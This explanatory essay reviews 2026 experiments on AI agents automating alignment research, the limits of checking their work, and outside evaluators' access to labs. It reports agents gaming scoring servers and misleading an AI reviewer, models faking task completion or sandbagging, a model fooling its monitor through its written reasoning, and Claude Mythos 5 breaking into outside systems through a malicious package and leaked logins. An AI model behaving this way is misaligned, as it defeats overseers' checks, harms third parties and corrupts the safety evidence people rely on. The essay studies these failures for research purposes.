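For most of their work, alignment researchers have no tool like Lean that rejects wrong answers, but a few of their problems can be scored. In two experiments in 2026, researchers and fellows at Anthropic gave AI agents such problems. Both times the agents outscored the humans they were compared with, and the researchers could follow what the agents had done, although some agents cheated. Work that can't be scored is much harder to check, and the proxies companies use have already missed at least one serious failure.

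### The April experiment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model is trained on a weak model's imperfect labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a system more capable than they are. Both were small open models, the strong one about eight times the size of the weak one, and they had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

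The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 100 per cent means that the strong model did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23 per cent of the gap. After five days the agents had a method that recovered 97 per cent. They had worked for a combined 800 hours or so, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

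The comparison favours the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The 97 per cent figure is probably too high as well. Wen and colleagues withheld the correct labels from the agents but let them submit predictions to a scoring server without limit. An agent that can check its score hundreds of times will gradually fit its method to those particular test questions, even without deliberate gaming.

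Testing the methods on new tasks gives a better idea of how good they were. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on judging answers to mathematics problems and 47 per cent on judging computer code, which was still double the human result. Their second-best method recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The researchers could adjust the settings for each new task but not the method itself.

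Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a large model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the range of chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 remains untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking the large model only to choose between A and B was a poor way to draw out its knowledge. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked on.

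### How the agents cheated

In the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually the right one, so it ignored the teacher and always chose that answer. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted the programs by which AI model had written them, because some models wrote more correct programs than others.

Some agents used the scoring server to find out the labels. If an agent changes only one prediction and its score goes up, the new prediction must be right. These agents did this for the five test questions they were least sure about. Others trained the same model many times from different random starting points, kept the version that happened to score best and used it to train the next one.

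Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating, and that human inspection of both results and methods is still essential.

Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them, which supports Leike's claim that judging an idea is easier than having one. They don't expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results, because agents would then have no reason to prefer methods that people can understand. They suggest training agents to be intelligible too.

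### The August experiment

Chen and colleagues tried to make cheating harder. They had AI agents try to correct ten failures of AI models, including flattery, lying under pressure and inventing facts. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of earlier research, propose a way to retrain a small open model, train it for about half an hour and send the result to a separate evaluator. Because the agent submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, it could not work out the correct answers by changing them one at a time.

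The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, which falls sharply if a method does badly on any of them. If a method closes half of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but only 4 per cent of it on a third, the ordinary average is 35 per cent, but the geometric mean is 22 per cent. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise to new tests.

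Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten, the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then invented scenarios meant to bring out each failure, talked to the retrained models and scored their behaviour. Models retrained with the agents' methods did better than the originals in almost every case. These audits are the cleanest evidence because the researchers didn't use them to choose anything, whereas the hidden benchmarks had helped them decide which methods to take forward.

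The comparison with people is weaker. The 28 researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

But each researcher had to submit an idea without seeing its score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after the check for damage to the model's other abilities. A researcher who had seen that zero would probably have changed the idea and tried again, as the agents did all day. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

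They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scores, which biases it upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high by luck alone. There were roughly four human ideas per failure, and the best score among four equally good ideas would be about 2 points too high.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* found that scores for following instructions fell under all ten of the agents' reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. The check for such damage could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but not a substantial loss. A company might not want a model that flatters its users less but follows a tenth fewer of their instructions.

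Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what a company would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the model scored 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the result is weak evidence about failures outside it.

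Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed across all their runs, AI monitors flagged 39 as cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported was among the 39. The count includes only the cheating that the monitors could recognise, often because the agent had written down its intentions.

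Chen and colleagues first called their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "Reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. In the text, they also changed the claim that their methods "preserved" the models' general abilities to say that the methods "largely" did so. The new wording fits the evidence better, since every failure in the experiment already had several benchmarks when the agents started.

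### Why reviewers may miss the errors that matter

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because of a warning from Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues explain how a safety assessment could look convincing and still be badly wrong, even without deliberate sabotage by agents.

In one imagined programme, each generation of agents helps people assess the next. If the research finds no way to make the next generation safe, people at least know they have failed. It would be worse if unnoticed errors in the research led them to believe they had succeeded.

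Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors in fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can write down an exact rule for it, but people are very good at it. Working out what a set of honesty tests implies about a system more capable than its testers is also fuzzy, and people may be consistently wrong about it. Checking their conclusions directly would mean giving the system a real chance to do serious harm, which is too dangerous.

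Training could make the remaining errors harder to find. Developers reward agents for work that reviewers approve, so agents learn to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a body of work, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training then removes nine-tenths of those 80 and none of the other 20. The agent now makes only 28 mistakes, but reviewers catch just 8 of them. The share they catch has fallen from 80% to about 29%, so a clean review is weaker evidence that the work is sound.

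Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model could see the name and hide those goals during the test. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake. Agents also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, and some arguments about very capable systems may be too hard for people to follow.

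Today's agents already make many errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 per cent of the time. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Human science is full of errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment lacks a safe way to correct such errors, because researchers may learn that an assessment was too optimistic only after a misaligned system is released.

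This claim, like Wentworth's point about missing feedback, seems too strong for 2026 systems. Their developers have found serious faults after release and still had time to correct them.

### Ten studies with the same blind spot

Studies can also mislead people even when each one is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all conclude a new system is safe and rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

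As an invented example, suppose a safe system is certain to pass each study, an unsafe one has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and people initially think the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them in a row. After ten passes, the chance that the system is unsafe is 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent.

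Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would let any system pass. An unsafe system then passes all ten with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101. If a system passes all ten, the chance that it is unsafe is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 per cent. Another thousand studies with the same assumption would barely change this, because they can't show whether the assumption is true.

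| Evidence | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10 passes, independent studies | 0.1% |
| 10 passes, 10% chance of a shared false assumption | 9.2% |
| 1,010 passes, same 10% chance | 9.1% |
| Two sets of 10 passes, each set with its own separate 10% chance | 1.0% |

Ten studies that rest on a different assumption therefore do far more good than a thousand that rest on the old one. AI labour makes it easy to run the thousand studies, but it doesn't necessarily produce the different assumption.

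The result depends mainly on the 10 per cent chance of a shared false assumption, which an assessor would have to guess. If that chance were 1 per cent, about 1.1 per cent of the danger would remain. Bowkis and colleagues add that some connections between studies are easy to see, such as two papers using the same tool to inspect a model, but others are hidden. New connections can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new generation of agents learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible loses its value at once.

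People who work in the same field share assumptions, but copies of one model probably share more. In the August experiment, 98 per cent of the agents' methods against flattery used the same basic approach, and 95 per cent of those against power-seeking shared a different one. Agents that use the same method may make different mistakes, but a hidden flaw in the method would affect nearly all their results. Claude models also wrote the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating and ran the final audits. Chen and colleagues limited the damage this could do by using public benchmarks designed by other people, some of which score answers by fixed rules.

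### What the audits missed

Leike's evidence that alignment improves with effort came mainly from audits like those that ended the August experiment. Companies also run such audits before they release a model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had later found more severe misalignment than its audits had revealed.

The report covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

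Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it could reach was a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1 per cent as real. Anthropic concluded that the model tended to read evidence in ways that let it carry on with its task, and that it was willing to do harm to finish. The company had already described milder forms of both faults in its published reports on earlier models.

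Anthropic saw one faint warning in its tests before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model and left some alignment exercises out of the second, including tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

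The audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and looked partly real and partly simulated. Once Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rates, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the exercises were simulated. But the gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is large, and the earlier audits had not revealed it.

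A team of agents working to raise the old audit score would have had little direct reason to fix this fault, though they might have reduced it by accident. Anthropic found that this kind of biased reasoning had generally declined in its models over time, although nobody there had tracked it closely, and that adding a wider range of alignment exercises reduced it further. So work on known failures can reduce unknown ones, but here it did not reduce them enough.

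People also misread the evidence after the incidents. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that they thought their targets were simulated. By September, it had decided that the models' own statements did not justify such strong claims. Reaching that view took weeks of experiments on a handful of transcripts.

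### Aids to checking

Bowkis and colleagues think that a debate between AI systems in front of a human judge works best when a claim rests on a chain of deductions, because one false step is enough to refute it. A safety assessment, however, is a collection of probability estimates. In the example of the ten studies, all ten could be correct and the conclusion still far too confident. A good debater could help by pointing out that the studies share an assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how likely that assumption is to be false.

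Another approach is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones. This helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far that is true of alignment research. Some parts may be nearly as hard, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weaker, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new system. The answers then have to be combined, and existing methods don't handle the hidden connections between them.

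Anthropic hopes that developers could use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzy research. But nobody can measure how well training on work that people can check carries over to fuzzy research unless they already have some way of judging that research. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when the training carries over or a separate method of checking.

Pfau pointed out that replication loses much of its value when one model does all the work, and it is not clear that companies can get variety from AI agents on demand. In the April experiment, agents that started without separate directions soon converged on a few ideas. They finished at almost three times the human score, but well short of the 97 per cent that agents with different starting points reached. In August, giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference.

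AI reviewers are the only realistic way to check so much work. After the cyber incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found no further cases as serious as the four already known. An earlier AI search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of those four, which staff found only while gathering material for METR. The larger search is reassuring, but its reviewer came from the same model family as the models under review.

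Reviewers can also be misled by the reasoning they read. When Anthropic tested whether one of its AI monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning had persuaded it that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. The same monitor would have caught the two other incidents Anthropic tested, but one of them only because the model had noticed and described the harm, so removing the reasoning would not always help. Anthropic's newer monitors, built to stop models from escaping their test environments, did catch these incidents reliably.

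Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount people have to read. An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and developers would score it by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could then check the new studies carefully. The new studies would preserve whatever the original research had found, including its mistakes, so this method would save time without making the conclusions more reliable.

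They also propose testing reviewers with planted errors, much as Carlsmith suggested for philosophical arguments. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would look for them with the help of agents. A low score would show that people should not yet trust their own reviews, though a high score would not prove much. Companies could run this test now.

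## Whether AI can supply the missing concepts

A reviewer can check an answer for errors only if somebody has worked out the question. Research has a conceptual constraint when people don't yet know which question to ask or what would count as an answer. Biologists were in that position in 1971, when nobody could have listed the steps to a cure for cancer.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) defines conceptual questions much as Carlsmith does, as questions that people can make progress on by arguing but have no agreed way to settle. The Riemann hypothesis was never a conceptual question in this sense, even when proving it looked hopeless, because mathematicians agreed on what would count as a proof.

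### Two questions that resist a score

Alignment researchers have not settled what it would mean for a system smarter than its overseers to be aligned. A programmer can run a program to check whether a coding assistant did what she intended. But if a system redesigns a country's power grid in a way that no engineer can follow, any way of scoring the plan assumes an answer to the question of what alignment means. Scoring it by the engineers' approval would reward plans for looking good. Scoring it by how closely it matches the plan they would have made would penalize any plan better than theirs. Perhaps the right plan is the one they would want if they understood everything the system does, but nobody can observe that, and learning so much might change what they want.

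Researchers also don't know when evidence from weak models applies to strong ones. They can test whether a fix that works on one model works on another nearly five times as large, as Chen and colleagues did. But they care about a model more capable than its examiners, and to score a prediction about that model, they would already have to know whether it is aligned. Extending a trend from existing models assumes that the new one differs only in degree. A fix might reduce lying because a model has become honest, or because it has learned to avoid the lies that testers catch. If the small models can't recognise a test, their scores may be the same in both cases.

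People sometimes find a way to score answers to a question like this, as they did in 2023 with weak-to-strong generalisation. Agents later needed only days to beat the human score. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent such measures themselves only at a later stage of automation.

### Africa's forecast

David Africa, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that AI would soon take over carrying out alignment research but not defining its questions. He thought five properties make a task easy to automate: its results are easy to check, it is well specified, feedback comes fast, training data is plentiful, and it combines few fields. Running an experiment from a specification has most of these properties, and he expected AI to do nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months of March 2026.

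He expected much less help with formalization, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question that someone can work on. His examples include defining deceptive alignment exactly enough to write a test for it, and being confident that the test measures the right thing. His team stated in three of its five research agendas that it had not found the right precise questions. AI could suggest 20 formalizations, he wrote, but people would still have to judge which one captured the concern. He guessed that AI might make this work about twice as fast, with no larger speedup in the next 18 months, until about September 2027. He thought strategic judgement, such as deciding what the field should work on, would probably be the last thing AI took over.

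Africa admitted that the quantitative evidence on formalization was thin. Some of his evidence on strategic judgement was simply that AI companies hadn't claimed to be automating it. He named developments that could prove him wrong:

- Someone might build tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a proposed formalization.
- Gains in reasoning might suddenly spread from mathematics and code to other subjects.
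- Research taste might turn out to be a kind of search, so that what feels to people like an intuitive leap is something a fast machine can find step by step.

His forecasts about execution have missed in both directions so far. In the autumn, OpenAI's agents still needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours, so near-complete automation by March 2027 looks optimistic. But he also expected theoretical work to lag, and eight months later Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. His 18-month estimate is best read as a rough guess.

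Execution and judgement are also harder to separate than his categories suggest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent searching a model for failures has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read the results. So agents that only "execute" are already making small conceptual choices, most of which nobody reviews.

### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model usage and as much computing as those researchers thought the question needed. The researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One of the questions,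 on the structure of the personas that language models adopt, is close to an example Africa gave of something nobody has formalized.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

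The agents had ideas but failed to test them properly. Both graders said that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches. The agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-made datasets, gave up on them too early and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A second agent reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance, and the first responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent because they didn't recognise that the problem needed more work.

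Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Africa himself graded the paper on personas, and its failure fits his forecast. But a different grader gave the other paper an even lower score, and a repeat of one experiment using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly the same ways. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

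### Judging arguments and proposals

Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's research on supervising difficult work focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. His team didn't know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had human verdicts don't benefit from reasoning. If people decide at a glance which of two answers they prefer, a model that thinks for longer won't better predict their choice.

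Cooper and colleagues found something similar when they tested how well models judge arguments. They collected 951 critiques of philosophical and other positions, rated them by hand, and scored models by how often they ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting bad errors more heavily. Random ranking scored 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.080. Letting a model think first made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112.

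One argument was meant to derive a moral conclusion from two plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters scored this critique near zero, because the first premise is only about what somebody believes and the moral claim comes in with the second. Claude Opus 4 scored the critique 0.9 out of 1.

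Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to arguments. Their explanation is more hopeful than Leike's, because developers could in principle train on good arguments instead. They would need far more data, though. One person rated nearly all of the 951 critiques, spending roughly 5 to 15 minutes on each short one. The models compared all date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones among them generally did better, so today's models may do better still.

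Skill at judging research proposals is harder to score because experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare proposals that Claude had written. At first the researchers agreed only about 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after they discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues dropped weakly held judgements. Keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores raised it to 77 per cent. On those 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60 per cent, and nearly all the others were statistically hard to tell from chance.

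*TASTE* had to leave out the proposals on which experts stayed divided, and those probably include the most conceptual ones. One reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

Repeated revision doesn't seem to make up for weak judgement. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), one copy of a model found counterexamples to a definition and another repaired it, through thousands of cycles covering 20 concepts. The definitions grew longer but no more accurate. An AI judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did. A company that used agents to refine a definition of deception in this way might get a longer definition that is no more accurate.

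### Designing experiments on a given problem

Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight new AI research tasks, with at least two experts for each task. The model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, an estimated 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

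That is strong evidence that at least some research taste is within AI's reach. Deciding which experiment to run next is part of taste, and models went from far behind experts to level or better within a year. However, the clear score helped them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They did not measure how well models choose problems.

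An AI reviewer sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. But the experts' submissions also had none, so the result is stronger evidence that a week of optimisation doesn't call for new ideas than that AI in particular lacks invention.

Anthropic's August test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, fits the same pattern. Human ideas gave the agents no measurable advantage, but people had already picked the ten failures and the benchmarks that defined them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined that earlier step of creating benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas.

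The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test that comes closer to measuring whether a model can choose a research direction. Claude saw the record of a piece of research up to a detour and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the research had turned out, then compared that step with the human's. The judge preferred the model's step in 50 per cent of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60 per cent for Claude Mythos. If the human choice in each case led into a detour, the models only had to improve on poor choices, and a judge from the same family may have favoured them.

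### Many attempts or rare insight

A large supply of AI labour should produce more new concepts if they come from many attempts, some of them lucky. Varmus and Bishop weren't looking for a theory of cancer in the normal cells of chickens when the field funded virus research. Agents could follow thousands of leads that look just as unpromising. But extra agents of ordinary ability may add little if concepts come from a few people with unusual insight.

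*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature on four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The agents' ideas matched the human papers only 18 per cent as well as the human papers matched one another. The agents often arrived at the same problems as the human researchers but seldom the same approaches. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals improved the match only slightly.

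A proposal can resemble published papers without being good, and a truly new concept would count as a miss because it matches none of them. The model whose ideas matched best, Llama 4 Scout, got the lowest ratings from reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AI. None of the six models was among the strongest available. The same reviewers gave proposals with no human counterpart 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 72 for human papers that no proposal matched, so the unusual ideas were mostly not good ones that researchers had overlooked. But the reviewers read only 48 such proposals and could easily have missed an idea that turns up once in a thousand.

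Finding that idea may be harder than producing it. Suppose agents write 1,024 proposals, one of which contains the concept the field needs, and a judge compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win ten rounds. A judge who picks the better proposal in 60 per cent of comparisons, as Fable 5 does on TASTE, would have a 0.6 per cent chance of selecting it. A judge with the researchers' 77 per cent accuracy would have about a 7 per cent chance. If five such researchers decided each match by majority vote and made independent errors, their chance would be about 42 per cent. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so their votes would help much less. A brilliant proposal might be easier to recognise than these rates imply, or harder if it looks strange.

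The gains so far have come more from better models than from more copies of the same model. That favours the insight view for today's agents, but a later model could still have the insight. Companies could then copy that model, which they can't do with a gifted person.

In the meantime, researchers may become less able to supply the concepts themselves. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites Terence Tao's warning that handing questions of every difficulty to AI flattens a field's "difficulty profile". Researchers lose their sense of which problems are hard and which would be fruitful, and the few far-reaching questions become harder to pick out.

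In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer frmsaul (2026) proposes a large public benchmark for AI safety research, so that companies would compete on it as they do on coding. It would cover tasks with scores that anyone can check, such as making a model resist prompts that try to defeat its safeguards. frmsaul concedes that people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and says some questions are hard to score, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

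The benchmark could also reveal models that deliberately underperform. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research. On a scored task, testers can notice it by comparing a model's result with those of models of similar ability. They have no such comparison for conceptual questions, so a model that withheld a good idea would look the same as one that never had it.

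## Whether alignment researchers can run the experiments they need

Researchers can't always run the experiment that would answer a well-stated question. The experiment may cost too much or take too long, the company that owns the model may refuse access, or a bad result may do serious harm. AI labour should save a lot of time, help a little with access and do almost nothing to reduce the danger.

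### Cost and time

Most alignment experiments are quick and cheap. In Chen and colleagues' August experiment, each attempt at a fix took about half an hour of training on a small model, so one agent running continuously could in principle test 48 fixes a day. A drug trial takes years, and a fusion reactor takes longer. Agents already write the code and run the tests for such experiments, which leaves people short of time to interpret the results.

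Some experiments on larger models need far more computing power. In 2024, Anthropic researchers cataloguing the concepts one Claude model uses internally thought that finding all of them would take much more computing power than training the model had. Agents might make such a search more efficient, but they can't supply the chips for it, and they also need chips to run.

In a sample week in July, safety work got about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research computing power and AI-driven research got about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two categories may overlap. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if companies agreed to slow down together.

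Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that in December 2025 Anthropic had computing power equal to about 1.2 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. If half went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, safety's 6 per cent of that half would be about 36,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks a million H100s could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, so by this very rough calculation safety's share would support about one. Anthropic has probably added chips since December 2025.

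In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* how much computing power the company's new monitoring uses. OpenAI had earlier promised 20 per cent to its Superalignment team, but the monitoring uses its computing power to watch models at work, so it doesn't count towards that promise. Better monitoring may still produce data that researchers can use.

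A company could give safety research more computing power by taking it from capability research or from customers. The economist Gan (2026) modelled this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In his baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. But Gan assumes that using computing power for safety research produces knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous. If researchers can't run the experiments needed to produce this knowledge, the extra computing power will achieve much less.

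Anthropic also cites the need for large models as a reason to keep building them. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported in February 2026 that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended dropping the company's pledge to pause by arguing that staying at the frontier lets it do empirical safety research. His argument is strongest for experiments that don't work on smaller models, and nobody knows what share of alignment research depends on such experiments. If the share is large, only the few companies that own the strongest models can do much of the research, unless they give outside researchers access.

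### Who can study the strongest models

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model for a short time just before its release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days in September, through the same kind of API that customers use. METR looked at how much the model might speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

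Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by sending the model questions.

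WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since carried this out quite differently.

Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR was then the only evaluator at the highest of three access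 levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. Evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

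OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
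- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

OpenAI will decide which employees Apollo can talk to, and it allowed METR a narrower investigation than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Altman had promised "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

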